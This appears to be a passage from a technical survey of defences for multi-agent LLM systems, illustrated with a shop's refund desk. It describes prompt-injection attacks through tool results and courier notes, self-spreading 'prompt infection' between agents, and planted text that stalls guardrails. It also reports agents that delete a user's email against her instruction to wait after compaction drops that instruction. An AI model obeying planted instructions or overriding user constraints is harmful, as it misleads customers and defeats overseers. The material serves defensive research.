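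The researchers tested LEANGUARD on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telecom company. They used five Qwen models and ran each one 278 times in each condition.

| | No checker | Checker, bare denial | Checker, denial with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Runs that another model judged to break the company's policy | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

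Without the checker, the agents carried out at least 33 calls that the rules forbid, in 28 of 1,390 runs. With it they carried out none, but a working checker guarantees that result, so its effect on completion is more informative. The completion rate fell by 3.8 percentage points when the agent learned only that its call had not run. It fell by 1.8 points, too little to distinguish from chance, when the agent also learned which rule had failed and what to do about it.

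Many of the denials depended on what had happened earlier in the conversation. Of the 1,702 calls that LEANGUARD stopped in these runs, 338 would have changed something without the customer's confirmation, and 411 came too early, for example before the agent had looked up the order. Some of the stops were questionable. Two rules that were stricter than the companies' own policies accounted for 164 of them, and faults in the software that supplies the checker with facts caused another 72.

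Giving reasons for denials helped because they named a step the agent could take, such as asking the customer to confirm. Agents later completed 9.1% of the actions LEANGUARD had denied when it gave a reason, compared with 5.5% when it didn't. Lean can also search for a permitted version of a denied call. If an account has spent 60 of its 100 units and the agent proposes to spend 70, the search can suggest 40. It found a provably acceptable edit for 88 of 252 denials caused by a wrong value, and 64 of those edits sent a refund to the original payment method. The researchers ran this search only after the tests, so no agent has yet used its suggestions. Refund suggestions also need care, since reducing a $95 refund to the $55 left under a limit would underpay the customer.

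On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, LEANGUARD cut the success of direct prompt injection from 57.9% to 5.9%, and of injection through tool results and other outside material from 22.3% to 3.8%. But the rules were too tight. The agents had permission only to read, so completion of legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, and the overall result mostly measures the effect of banning changes. The telecom tasks rarely require any changes, so they are a fair test of the checker for read-only work. In those tasks, completion stayed at about 75% while the success of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

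### When only part of an instruction changes

A permission depends on facts, such as the price and the customer's consent, and it should lapse when one of them changes, even if its token is still valid. Cancelling every permission and asking again is the simplest response, but it becomes tiresome when a customer has approved several things and changes one. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes cancelling only the permissions that depended on what changed. The software keeps a graph of what the user has authorised, what trusted sources report, and what follows from these. Every item has a version number, and every derived item stores the version numbers of the items it depends on.

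Suppose a user asks an agent to book flights for passengers A and B and sets a limit of $100 for each. The agent finds a fare of $80 for B. Then the user moves B's trip to Saturday:

1. The software replaces B's date and increases its version number.
2. It follows the graph to everything that depended on the old date, which includes B's flight and fare, and marks those items out of date. Nothing about A depends on B's date, so A's booking keeps its approval.
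3. The agent finds a Saturday flight for $120. The software compares the fare with B's limit and finds it $20 too high.
4. The software asks the user whether to raise B's limit, and asks nothing else.
5. If the user agrees, the software checks the booking again on the updated graph, and once more just before it runs.

When an item changes, the software has to recompute it and everything that depends on it, directly or indirectly. Some results also need separate approval. If the user pays a $348 fare with a non-refundable $500 certificate, she loses $152, so she has to accept that loss as well as approve the payment. A customer's approval cannot override business rules, however.

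Wang and colleagues tested the method with three models on 50 airline tasks and 114 shop tasks from τ²-bench. Without any control, 75 of the 492 runs included an unsafe change, compared with 8 when the graph was used. Three rival systems, including Progent, had between 41 and 45 such runs. For a more controlled comparison, the researchers built a set of cases in which a permission or a fact changes just before an action. The software could then obtain a limited number of missing approvals or facts.

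| After a change, the software | Completed safely, up to 4 missing items | Completed safely, up to 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Reuses old approvals without checking them | 25% | 25% |
| Cancels every permission | 37.5% | 79.2% |
| Cancels only what depended on the change | 91.7% | 100% |

Cancelling everything never caused an unsafe action in these cases, but it used up the questions before the work was done. The researchers designed the cases around the problem their method solves, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how the method would perform in ordinary use. The method also requires developers to list each tool's dependencies correctly. If they forget that B's fare depends on the date, the old approval will remain in force after the date changes.

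### Labelling data by its source

Histories and dependency graphs cover what the customer asked for, but an agent also acts on text from elsewhere. A provenance label marks where a piece of data came from and how far to trust it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft that uses these labels to decide, in four steps, which tool calls may run.

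**Labelling.** Each tool attaches a label for integrity and confidentiality to the data it returns. Integrity is either trusted (*T*) or untrusted (*U*). Confidentiality can be a list of the people who may read the data. At the refund desk, an order's price is trusted, and both the customer and the staff may read it. A courier's note is untrusted.

**Combining.** When software combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people allowed to read both may read it:

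(*i*₁, *R*₁) ⊔ (*i*₂, *R*₂) = (*U* if either *i* is *U*, otherwise *T*; *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂).

Suppose the shop keeps a fraud note that only staff may read. Then only staff may read a message that combines the note with the order's details.

Software can't reliably determine which part of a prompt led a model to write a particular tool call, so FIDES gives the output the combined label of everything in the model's context.

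Before a tool runs, ordinary code checks the label against a policy and blocks any call the policy doesn't allow. One policy allows a consequential call only if the call and its arguments are trusted. Another allows the agent to send data only if every recipient may read it, so the mail agent could not email the fraud note to the customer.

Like SEAgent's rule, this basic form of the method would block the genuine refund for the cracked kettle, because the courier's note makes the agent's whole context untrusted.

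FIDES deals with this by hiding data. If a tool's result would lower the trust level of the agent's context or narrow its list of readers, the software stores the result in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can still use the data without reading it. For example, it can write `send_email(to=customer, body=#read_delivery_0)`, and the software inserts the courier's text when the tool runs. A policy can then require a trusted recipient while accepting an untrusted body, so the courier's text can't change where the email goes.

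Sometimes the agent needs to know something about the hidden text. FIDES can pass the text to a second model that has no tools and restrict its answer to a fixed format. For example, if the agent asks whether the driver recorded any damage, the second model can return only yes or no. The answer is still untrusted, but its label also records that it carries one bit of information. A policy may accept the answer because one bit is too little to hold an instruction. The answer can still be false, so a shop that pays based on what the driver wrote needs other evidence too.

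Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the set of simulated attacks used to test Progent and SEAgent. FIDES stopped every attack when it had suitable policies. Practical attacks succeeded when the policies were switched off, so hiding data alone was not enough. With enforcement on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. With enforcement off, its extra components reduced completion by 6.3%. Both models are old, and newer ones may handle the variables better.

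Like Progent, FIDES trusts the user's messages, so a trusted label can't replace the refund desk's check on who owns the order. FIDES also tracks only direct copying of data, so someone who can watch which tools an agent calls may still infer some of what the agent read.

### Two other ways to separate trusted from untrusted data

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that CaMeL, another design of this kind, also keeps outside text away from the model that plans the work. The plan is a program in a restricted form of Python. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), the system checks each tool call against the origin of the data it uses. The same paper criticises the choice of Python because features such as dynamic typing make it hard to prove, before a program runs, where its data can go. FIDES needs no such program because its model chooses one call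 at a time and the system tracks the labels as it goes.

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) splits the agent into a trusted agent with full privileges and an untrusted agent with restricted ones. Only the untrusted agent reads outside text. The trusted agent receives an identifier that stands for the text, much like a FIDES variable. The system runs further checks when untrusted data is about to influence a privileged action.

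Kim and colleagues describe an attack that doesn't require planting an instruction that conflicts with the user's. A user asks an agent to find a program's installation guide and follow it, and the agent finds a fake guide that installs malware. Software that looks for suspicious commands might miss this because the user asked the agent to follow the guide. A label still works, since the guide came from the open web.

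The main measure, the secure utility rate, combines doing the task with resisting attacks. It rose from 27.8% for an ordinary agent to 55.7% on AgentDojo, and from 2.6% to 67.8% on AgentBench OS, which tests work in an operating system. The rate of successful attacks was zero on both, but many AgentDojo tasks were still not completed. These figures aren't comparable with those for FIDES, which used a different measure.

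### Instructions that a summary drops

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation approaches that limit, many systems replace the older part with a summary, a process called compaction. The summary usually keeps the task but can lose the conditions the user attached to it.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind the authorisation graph) tested this with an email agent in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026). They had in mind an incident in which an agent deleted email belonging to Meta's AI alignment director after she had told it to confirm before acting. In their test, the user asked the agent to suggest emails to delete and added "don't act until I tell you to." Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, when the user wrote something like "continue", it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28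 of those, the compaction summary had left out the instruction to wait.

The researchers then placed 15 such constraints in 150 long conversations covering chat, tool use and research. On average, the compaction methods kept 17% of the constraints, but the results varied widely. Keeping only the five most recent turns preserved almost none, because the constraints came at the start of the conversation. GPT-5.4 mini kept up to 98% in one kind of conversation and as few as 6.7% in another. On a separate set of 126 constraints that people had written in real software projects, no method kept more than 28.6%.

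Retention in the tool-use conversations depended heavily on length. It reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens (units of text somewhat shorter than a word) and fell as the conversations grew towards 100,000. A six-turn refund conversation will rarely be long enough to need a summary, but a project that an assistant works on for days will need many summaries.

Users can help a little by marking a constraint as important or repeating it. A better remedy was to have a small model read only the user's messages, copy any constraints into a separate list, and attach the list to each summary. This preserved 90% to 95% of the constraints. When the researchers then gave a model two possible actions, it chose the permitted one 93% to 96% of the time, compared with about 54% with the summary alone and 50% for guessing. Shah and Kathrotia add that the software should extract the constraints before outside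 text enters the context, so that planted text can't alter the list.

The model may ignore even a preserved instruction. When the researchers repeated the instruction to the email agent after compaction, it still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. A rule outside the model is safer for any constraint that software can check. If `delete_email` requires a confirmation in the history, the rule applies whether or not the summary mentions one. The list remains useful for constraints that are hard to write as rules, such as a request to keep messages friendly.

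### Memories that lose their source

Some agents also keep a long-term memory, for which a model condenses each conversation into short summaries. These summaries can omit the limits on how the agent may use the information. Suppose a courier's note claims that customer 208 wants future refunds on a new card. If the front agent's memory keeps only "customer 208 wants refunds on the new card", the claim looks like her own request, and next month's refund could go to a stranger.

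In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) use the term "authority collapse" for cases where a stored memory gives a claim more authority than its source had. They built 350 pairs of conversations. Both conversations in a pair contain the same claim, but the user makes it in only one of them. They tested seven ways of writing memories with each of seven models, and authority collapse occurred at least once in 48 of the 49 combinations. The other combination avoided it by retaining none of the 350 unauthorised claims.

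That count shows how widespread the problem is, but not how often it happens. On average across all combinations, 17.8% of the unauthorised claims gained authority, 8.2% entered memory with their limits intact, and 74% never entered memory. Of the claims that entered memory, about two-thirds (17.8 / 26.0) lost their limits.

The researchers also gave agents memories directly and watched what they did.

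| What the agent receives | Unauthorised actions taken | Authorised actions taken |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim, with its source described in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim, with a correct authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim and its source in words, with a correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

Given only the claim, the agents acted on unauthorised claims about as often as on authorised ones. Describing the source helped somewhat, but labelling the claim with what it may authorise helped far more.

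In a full system, a model has to assign these labels when it writes the memory. Zhan and colleagues chose the most accurate model for this job, which agreed with the reference labels 98.7% of the time. Unauthorised actions fell from 59 of 350 cases to none, while authorised ones went from 139 to 140. A true failure rate of nearly 1% could still produce no failures in 350 cases. The labelling model also reads untrusted text, so an attacker could target it. Where possible, the software that stores a memory should copy the label from the original message instead of having a model infer it.

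### When everything becomes untrusted

Labels eventually stop almost any useful agent from doing anything important. Such agents read data from outside the system, and combining labels can only make data less trusted, so after enough steps everything is untrusted.

Zhan and colleagues showed that this can happen in one version of their test, which gave every memory the lowest authority of any source in the conversation. Unauthorised actions fell to 5.1%, but so did authorised ones. In the full system, this method blocked every action of both kinds. Summaries have the same effect, because one untrusted note among fifty messages makes the whole summary untrusted.

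The damage comes from labelling too much text at once. When each memory had its own correct label, the agents kept taking authorised actions and rarely took unauthorised ones. For summaries, Shah and Kathrotia suggest condensing trusted and untrusted messages separately, tracking the source of each claim, or replacing old tool results with placeholders that the software can restore. FIDES keeps much of the data out of the context by hiding it in variables. Costa and colleagues also point to methods that estimate which messages influenced a model's answer and regenerate the answer from those alone, so that unrelated text doesn't affect the label.

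None of this helps when outside text has to determine the action. If a user asks an agent to complete whatever is on a shared to-do list, the agent must read the list to choose its tools, and anyone who can edit the list can influence that choice. In such cases, the shop can limit the agent to a few harmless tools or have a person approve each action. The refund desk can mostly avoid the problem, because the order database, the ledger and the customer's reply determine whether it pays. The courier's text can stay in a variable until a staff member needs to read it.

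## Checking messages between agents

Keeping the courier's text in a variable prevents it from changing where an email goes, but the text can still harm the recipient. Suppose a thief sets up a fake web page and adds a line to the courier's record saying that customers must confirm their card details there before a refund. The records agent includes the line in its report on order 4417, the front agent mistakes it for shop procedure, and the mail agent sends it to the customer in a genuine email from the shop.

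No agent exceeded its permissions. The records agent is allowed to write to the front agent, the front agent is allowed to ask for an email, and the email went to the right customer. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) points out that messages between agents serve as both task data and control signals. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a tool result contains an instruction for a compliance agent to approve every request. The agent sends an approval to the orchestrator, which acts on it without checking again.

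### Instructions that spread

In *Prompt Infection*, an early demonstration of how planted text spreads between agents, Lee and Tiwari (2024) put instructions in emails, PDFs and web pages. The instructions told the first agent to do something harmful and to repeat them to the next agent. Each agent copied the instructions, so they reached agents that never read outside material. The data theft test needed three agents, one to read the document, another to fetch private records and a third to send them out.

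The agents ran on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Attacks succeeded about 20% less often when each agent received only part of the message history, because a single agent that ignored the text stopped it from spreading further. GPT-4o was better at recognising attacks, but once compromised it carried out the harmful task more accurately. In a simulated town of 50 agents that talked in pairs, instructions given to one agent reached all the others in about 11 turns, but only if they also caused the software to rate them as an important memory. Otherwise they stopped spreading after three turns.

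Lee and Tiwari's defence put the sending agent's name in front of each message. Used alone, this cut the attacks' success rate by only 5%. Combined with an instruction never to alter the user's request, it brought the rate down to 3%. The label identifies the sender, but the receiving model can still follow instructions in the message. Lee and Tiwari wrote their attacks by hand, and they warn that automatically generated ones can get past such defences.

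### Proving who sent a message

Software can check who sent a message more reliably than a model can. Paul and Nandy gave every message a cryptographic signature and a list of the agents that had contributed to it. They tested this defence and three others on six agents that analysed financial documents. The others were screening every message for instructions and unexpected formats, limiting each agent to the tools for its role, and flagging messages that departed from the usual pattern of communication.

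| Defence | Attacks through tool results | Attacks through agents' messages | Attacks on the orchestrator's coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt only | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signatures | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Screening | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools limited by role | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Flagging unusual messages | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

The result for signatures is surprising because a signature stops an outsider from posing as the records agent but can't show that the agent wrote its message for a good reason. If planted text misleads the agent, the surrounding software will still sign its report, and the signature will be valid. Yet Paul and Nandy say the attacks that signatures prevent include a compromised agent planting instructions in its own output. The fall to 2.8% may therefore depend on how the researchers inserted their attack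 messages.

The paper reports that overall attack success fell from 31.2% to 4.2%, but weighting its categories by the number of attack types gives a final rate of about 3.2%. Both figures are rough because the tests used a fixed set of attacks on models from 2024. Signing and screening added 225 milliseconds to a 4.8-second job with 15 messages.

The screening model also wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless content. In each refund conversation, the front agent sends three requests to specialists and gets three replies. These internal messages total 60,000 a day, so wrongly flagging 2.3% of them would give the desk about 1,380 false alarms a day.

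### MAS-Guard's charters and routes

MAS-Guard, which Kachuee and colleagues built at Oracle, combines checks inside each agent with checks on the messages between them. The owner of the system writes a charter for each agent, stating its purpose, what it may send and receive, and which broad capabilities it has. A separate configuration, called the control plane, links each running agent to its charter and lists which agents may write to which. In simplified form, the refund desk might have:

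```
charter records_agent
    purpose          report the status of orders and deliveries
    may send         plain text
    must not send    web addresses, passwords
    banned topics    instructions to customers, requests for payment
    capabilities     no internet access, no running of code

routes
    records_agent -> front_agent    allow
    records_agent -> mail_agent     block
    any route not listed            block
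```

Ordinary code checks the route, format and capabilities, while a model checks whether the content of a message fits the sender's and receiver's charters.

MAS-Guard runs up to three local checks, called experts, inside an agent. One looks for attacks in the user's message, and another looks for planted instructions in a tool's result. The last runs before any tool call that the developers haven't marked as read-only, and checks whether the action serves the user's task. All three use Gemma 4, a model separate from the one running the agent.

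The fake payment page would pass through the checks as follows:

| Check | Performed by | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the courier's record contain an instruction to the agent? | Model | Uncertain, because the line resembles shop procedure |
| May the records agent write to the front agent? | Code | Allow |
| Is the report plain text? | Code | Allow |
| Does it contain a web address? | Code | Block |
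| Is it about a banned topic? | Model | Block, because it tells customers what to do |
| Does sending an email serve the customer's request? | Model | Allow, because she expects a confirmation |

Each check leads to one of four outcomes. *Allow* lets the event proceed. *Reflect* sends feedback to the agent so it can correct itself, and *confirm* holds the action until the user approves it. *Block* stops the message or action. If the checks disagree, the strictest outcome applies, so the web address alone stops the report.

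A block can also stop useful work. If the software discards the whole report, the front agent doesn't learn when the kettle arrived. With *reflect*, the records agent could send the report again without the address.

### Results on six benchmarks

Kachuee and colleagues tested MAS-Guard on 6,615 attacks and 1,850 ordinary tasks from six benchmarks. Four of these involve several agents: ACIArena, TAMAS, AgentLeak and a reconstruction of the OMNI-LEAK office system. ACIArena covers attacks that pass from agent to agent during coding and mathematics tasks, and TAMAS includes agents that impersonate others or work together against the user. The other two benchmarks, ASB and OverThink, have only one agent. OverThink's attacks plant text that makes a model reason for far longer than its task requires.

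| Agent model | Attack success, no guardrail | Attack success, MAS-Guard | Tasks completed, no guardrail | Tasks completed, MAS-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 27.1% | 4.8% | 50.0% | 48.4% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 30.6% | 4.2% | 50.7% | 50.2% |
| Grok-4.3 | 30.9% | 8.8% | 59.0% | 58.4% |

MAS-Guard had the lowest overall attack rate of the nine defences compared with each model. The researchers considered utility preserved if a defence's completion rate stayed above the lower end of the unprotected system's margin of error. That threshold was 47.9% for GPT-5.6-Terra, and MAS-Guard narrowly exceeded it. Some individual results were weaker than the averages. With Grok-4.3, for example, 26.6% of the attacks on ACIArena still succeeded.

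Charter quality matters a great deal, and these charters were good. A coding agent wrote them from each benchmark's documentation and from sample cases that weren't in the final test. For AgentLeak, the software filled in a new charter for each case from the benchmark's own lists of permitted and forbidden data. A hospital or bank would have to work out those lists itself, so the fall from 23.1% to 5.0% on AgentLeak with GPT-5.6-Terra mainly shows how well the checks enforce a policy that is already complete.

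The tests also provide little information about what happens after MAS-Guard intervenes. Nobody was available to answer requests for confirmation, so *confirm* had the same effect as *block*. The researchers measured task completion only when there was no attack. In one attack on ASB, a user's message combined a request for research on quantum computing with an instruction to use a malicious tool. MAS-Guard blocked the whole message, which prevented both the attack and the research.

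### Which checks did the work

Kachuee and colleagues repeated the tests on GPT-5.6-Terra with parts of MAS-Guard switched off. The overall figures in the table below are theirs, but the last two columns were calculated by weighting their results for each benchmark by its number of attacks.

| Checks switched on | All six benchmarks | Four with several agents | Two with one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
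| None | 27.1% | 14.0% | 38.1% |
| Routes, formats and capabilities | 26.4% | 13.3% | 37.4% |
| Meaning | 21.7% | 5.5% | 35.3% |
| Local | 7.8% | 10.8% | 5.3% |
| Local and meaning | 5.1% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| All | 4.8% | 5.0% | 4.7% |

Overall, local checks seem to account for most of the drop in attack success, but 3,594 of the 6,615 attacks were on single agents. Checks of meaning helped much more on the benchmarks with several agents, where, used alone, they cut attack success from 14.0% to 5.5%. Local checks cut it only to 10.8%.

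The check of meaning can block messages that pass the local checks. In one case from AgentLeak, an assistant sent a reviewer an ordinary draft letter that contained a Social Security number. The local checks found no planted instruction and let the letter through, but the check of meaning blocked it because the charter didn't allow the reviewer to have the number. In a case from TAMAS, an attacker posing as a director turned a quiz task for one student into a request for every student's records. The route, format and capabilities were all in order, and only the check of meaning blocked the request.

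MAS-Guard's checks of routes, formats and capabilities reduced attack success only from 27.1% to 26.4%. These rules were loose, so the result doesn't show that fixed rules in general fail against attacks on agents. MAS-Guard has only seven capabilities, such as internet access and running code. Its format check confirms that a message is plain text or JSON, a common format for structured data, but doesn't check which fields the message contains. Most of the attacks used permitted routes and formats, so they didn't violate the rules.

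The researchers also left out many of these rules. They applied no charter rules for OverThink, switched off the capability check for ASB, and let messages through on unlisted routes for ACIArena.

No part of MAS-Guard checks a tool call's arguments the way the refund policy does. The check before a tool call tests only whether the kind of action fits the task, and its summary of the proposed call leaves out the arguments. It could therefore treat a `pay_refund` call for order 4417 the same as one for a stranger's order 5120, unless the order numbers appeared earlier in the conversation. A rule that looks up the order's owner would stop the call for order 5120 every time. The ablation didn't test such rules, so the 26.4% figure isn't evidence against them. Progent, whose rules cover arguments, stopped most attacks on ASB, though with a different model.

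Kachuee and colleagues state that with an outside company's agent, such as the courier's, MAS-Guard can check only the messages in and out, and it can't undo what that agent has already done. They also assume that the software connecting the agents is trustworthy and passes every message to MAS-Guard. They describe MAS-Guard as a complement to access control and tool permissions, so the refund desk would still need its narrow tokens and its refund policy.

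### Rules about the order of calls

A route rule treats every message between two agents the same way, regardless of when it is sent. ControlValve, which Jha and colleagues presented in 2026, also restricts when one agent may call another. Kachuee and colleagues describe it as a defence based on permitted control-flow graphs. Such a graph specifies which steps may follow each step.

At the refund desk, a graph might allow the front agent to call the refunds agent only after the records agent has reported and the customer has replied. If planted text in the report led the front agent to request a payment immediately, the software would stop the call because the customer had not yet replied. MAS-Guard's route rule would allow the call, because the front agent may always write to the refunds agent. But the graph would not catch the fake payment page, because the mail agent sends its email at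 the usual point in the conversation and only the content is wrong.

Fixed rules can also take account of where the content came from. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present FORGE, which, like SEAgent, keeps a graph of earlier events and checks it just before an action runs. FORGE's rules are in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from known ones. Two of the paper's rules, followed by one for the refund desk, read:

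```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, e2), Tainted(e2).
Deny(a)    :- SendsEmail(a), HasLink(a), Tainted(a).
```

The first line marks anything from an untrusted source as tainted. The second marks anything that depends on something tainted, so the mark passes from the courier's record to the records agent's report, the front agent's request, and then the email. It would pass through twenty agents in the same way. The third line denies any email that has the mark and contains a link, so no model has to recognise the attack.

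Like SEAgent and FIDES, FORGE can't detect whether outside text had any effect, so this rule would also deny an email with a link to the shop's own help page unless the shop added an exception for its own addresses. Palumbo and colleagues report that FORGE resisted attacks on AgentDojo about as well as information-flow control, the approach FIDES takes, and completed substantially more tasks. As with LEANGUARD, FORGE's guarantee depends on a correct policy and accurate facts.

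### When planted text stalls the guardrail

A model that checks messages has to read the same untrusted text as the agents, so attackers can target it too. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Shield to Target* that planted text can make a reasoning guardrail useless by causing it to produce a much longer safety analysis than necessary while the agent waits for the verdict. The attacker doesn't have to persuade the guardrail that a harmful action is safe. Across eight models, the guardrails generated 13 to 63 times as much text as usual.

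In one multi-agent system, a single check took more than 12 minutes. Four agents shared the guardrail that ran it, so the others waited about two minutes each, and throughput fell by 23%. At the refund desk, one poisoned delivery note could delay customers who have nothing to do with it.

A time limit ends the wait, but the software then has to act without a verdict. Zhou and colleagues tried both ways of doing this on ten online shopping tasks, with a limit of 30 seconds:

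| Condition | Tasks completed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | The guardrail finished every check |
| Attack, allow after 30 seconds | 6 of 10 | The agent submitted a payment that the guardrail had not reviewed |
| Attack, block after 30 seconds | 3 of 10 | The software blocked 34 of 55 actions |

Ten tasks are too few to measure the rates precisely, but the dilemma doesn't depend on the exact rates. Capping the length of the guardrail's answer leads to the same dilemma. A filter for planted instructions missed the attack because the text was fluent and looked like safety analysis. Using a better model isn't a reliable fix either. Zhou and colleagues say that more capable guardrails can reason for longer, although in their shopping test a small model, GPT-4o mini, slowed down more than the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

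The same choice arises in MAS-Guard, which had 45 seconds to process each event in the experiments. If time runs out, it cancels the unfinished checks, records the timeout and lets the event through. Its local checks return only a decision and a short reason with a length limit, which should make them harder to stall. The benchmarks don't show whether this works, because OverThink's attacks are designed to slow the agent rather than the guardrail.

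The timeout can work differently for different actions. The refund desk could let a help-page search proceed after a timeout but hold `pay_refund` and `send_email`. Giving each agent its own share of the guardrail's capacity would keep one poisoned document from delaying the other agents.

### Fixed rules or a model's judgement

A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, and planted text can't override it. Code that compares an order's owner with the logged-in customer also takes a predictable time to run. But somebody has to define the rule precisely. A shop can do that for refund amounts, but it would struggle to write code that distinguishes a normal delivery report from one that contains a false procedure. A model can make that distinction from a sentence in a charter.

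A model that checks messages will sometimes be wrong in ways that are hard to predict. In the MAS-Guard comparison, the rival guardrail AgentDoG blocked a harmless web search for the name of the Zodiac killer, and the agent gave no answer. MAS-Guard's own check of meaning once blocked a document request that the charter allowed.

In the same comparison, strict separation sometimes stopped more attacks than judgement did. With GPT-5.6-Terra, FIDES, which keeps outside text away from the planning model, had a higher overall attack success rate than MAS-Guard, but most of the attacks that succeeded against it were on single agents. On the four benchmarks with several agents, weighted as before, 1.4% of attacks succeeded against FIDES and 5.0% against MAS-Guard, and both completed about 40% of tasks. With Grok-4.3, the attack success rates were 4.0% and 13.6%, but FIDES completed only 44% of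 tasks, compared with 53% for MAS-Guard.

The refund desk can avoid much of the problem by limiting what its agents can write. The front agent needs to send the refunds agent only an order number, an amount and a reason from a fixed list. Code can check all three, and the message has no free text that could hide an instruction. Most confirmation emails can similarly use a template that contains only the shop's own links. The records agent's reports are harder to reduce to fields, because no list covers every way a delivery can go wrong. A check of meaning is most useful for these reports, and if it fails, the fixed rules on payments and emails still apply.

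## Asking a person to approve an action

The refund desk's limit of $150 a conversation also stops an honest customer who returns two faulty $95 grinders. Code can't determine whether the second grinder is faulty, but a member of staff can ask for a photograph. Holding the refund call for a person to approve works well here, as long as the software holds few enough calls for staff to read each one properly.

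### Which actions to hold

The UT Austin lecture *Authorization you build* sorts actions by their consequences and by how easy they are to reverse. Reading runs automatically, and so do edits to a private copy of code. Sending an email or publishing a grade requires a person to approve that exact action. Deleting data requires two people, or an emergency procedure with stronger logging and a later review.

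If the shop applied this scheme literally, it would hold every refund and confirmation email for approval, a total of 20,000 calls a day. To decide which irreversible actions a person should approve, the shop also needs to consider how much money is at stake, what data the action exposes, and whether untrusted text influenced the request.

| Proposed call | Can the shop undo it? | Money or data at stake | Influence of outside text | Decision |
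|---|---|---|---|---|
| `close_case` | Yes, staff can reopen the case | None | Unimportant | Run |
| `send_email`, from a template | No | The customer's own refund reference | None | Run |
| `send_email`, quoting the courier | No | Free text under the shop's name | Yes | Hold |
| `pay_refund`, $40 on the kettle | Only if the customer cooperates | $40 | None | Run |
| `pay_refund`, second grinder | Only if the customer cooperates | $190 in total | None | Hold |
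| `pay_refund`, to a new card | Probably not | $40, perhaps to a thief | Possible | Hold |

A request for a refund on a stranger's order isn't in the table because a fixed rule already denies it. Sending it to a reviewer would take up her time and give a persuasive fraudster a second chance.

### The reviewers' load

If these criteria hold 1% of the desk's 120,000 daily tool calls, staff must make 1,200 decisions a day. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the median decision took 16 seconds with a plain prompt and 33 seconds with one that explained the action's consequences. At 33 seconds each, 1,200 decisions take 11 hours. If they all arrive within an eight-hour day, one comes in every 24 seconds on average, so a single reviewer would fall steadily behind.

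Holding all 10,000 refunds for approval would require about 92 hours of review a day, or 17 people each reviewing for five and a half hours. These estimates are low because they leave out time spent contacting a customer or waiting for a photograph.

### What a usable request shows

Hossain and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Planted text leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks for permission to send that file. The tool and the recipient are acceptable, so the reviewer can't detect the problem unless she knows what went into the file and what the user asked for.

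The researchers showed requests like this to 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions using one of four interfaces. Half the requests were unsafe.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact arguments of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The arguments, the user's instruction and a log of events in order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
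| The same facts, with the consequence stated and linked to its evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the difference between the last two rows is small enough to be due to chance. Stating the consequence didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of steps, where reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either interface.

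Suppose 12 of the refund desk's 1,200 held requests are fraudulent. At the rates in the table, reviewers would approve about seven of them with a short description and three with the best interface. They would also refuse about 100 legitimate requests with the short description and 170 with the best interface. The real figures would differ, because people who expect half the requests to be unsafe are probably more suspicious than people who rarely encounter fraud.

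For the second grinder, a usable request might look like this:

```
PAY         $95.00 on order 6031, to the original card
CUSTOMER    377, logged in
SHE WROTE   "The second grinder is faulty too."
ROUTE       front agent -> refunds agent
OUTSIDE TEXT IN THIS REQUEST   none
EFFECT      $190 refunded today. Hard to recover once paid.
HELD        total is over $150
DECIDE BY   14:20

[Pay $95]  [Ask for a photograph]  [Offer a replacement]  [Refuse]
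```

Ordinary code fills in these lines from the login, the databases and the record of events. The prompt leaves out the agent's explanation because planted text could have influenced it. The line about recovery is there because *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should show whether someone can undo the action. The two middle buttons give the reviewer alternatives to paying or refusing outright. If she offers a replacement, the system treats it as a new action with its own checks.

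### Tying approval to one action

The reviewer has approved a $95 refund on order 6031 to a particular card. She hasn't approved "sorting out the grinders", and the agent shouldn't be able to use her approval for anything else. UT Austin's lecture enforces this with a digest, a short fingerprint that software computes from the full content of a request. Changing the amount from $95 to $96 produces a different digest. The approval record contains:

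- the digest of the exact request
- the identity of the person who approved it
- an expiry time, 15 minutes after approval in the lecture's example
- a random number that the software accepts only once

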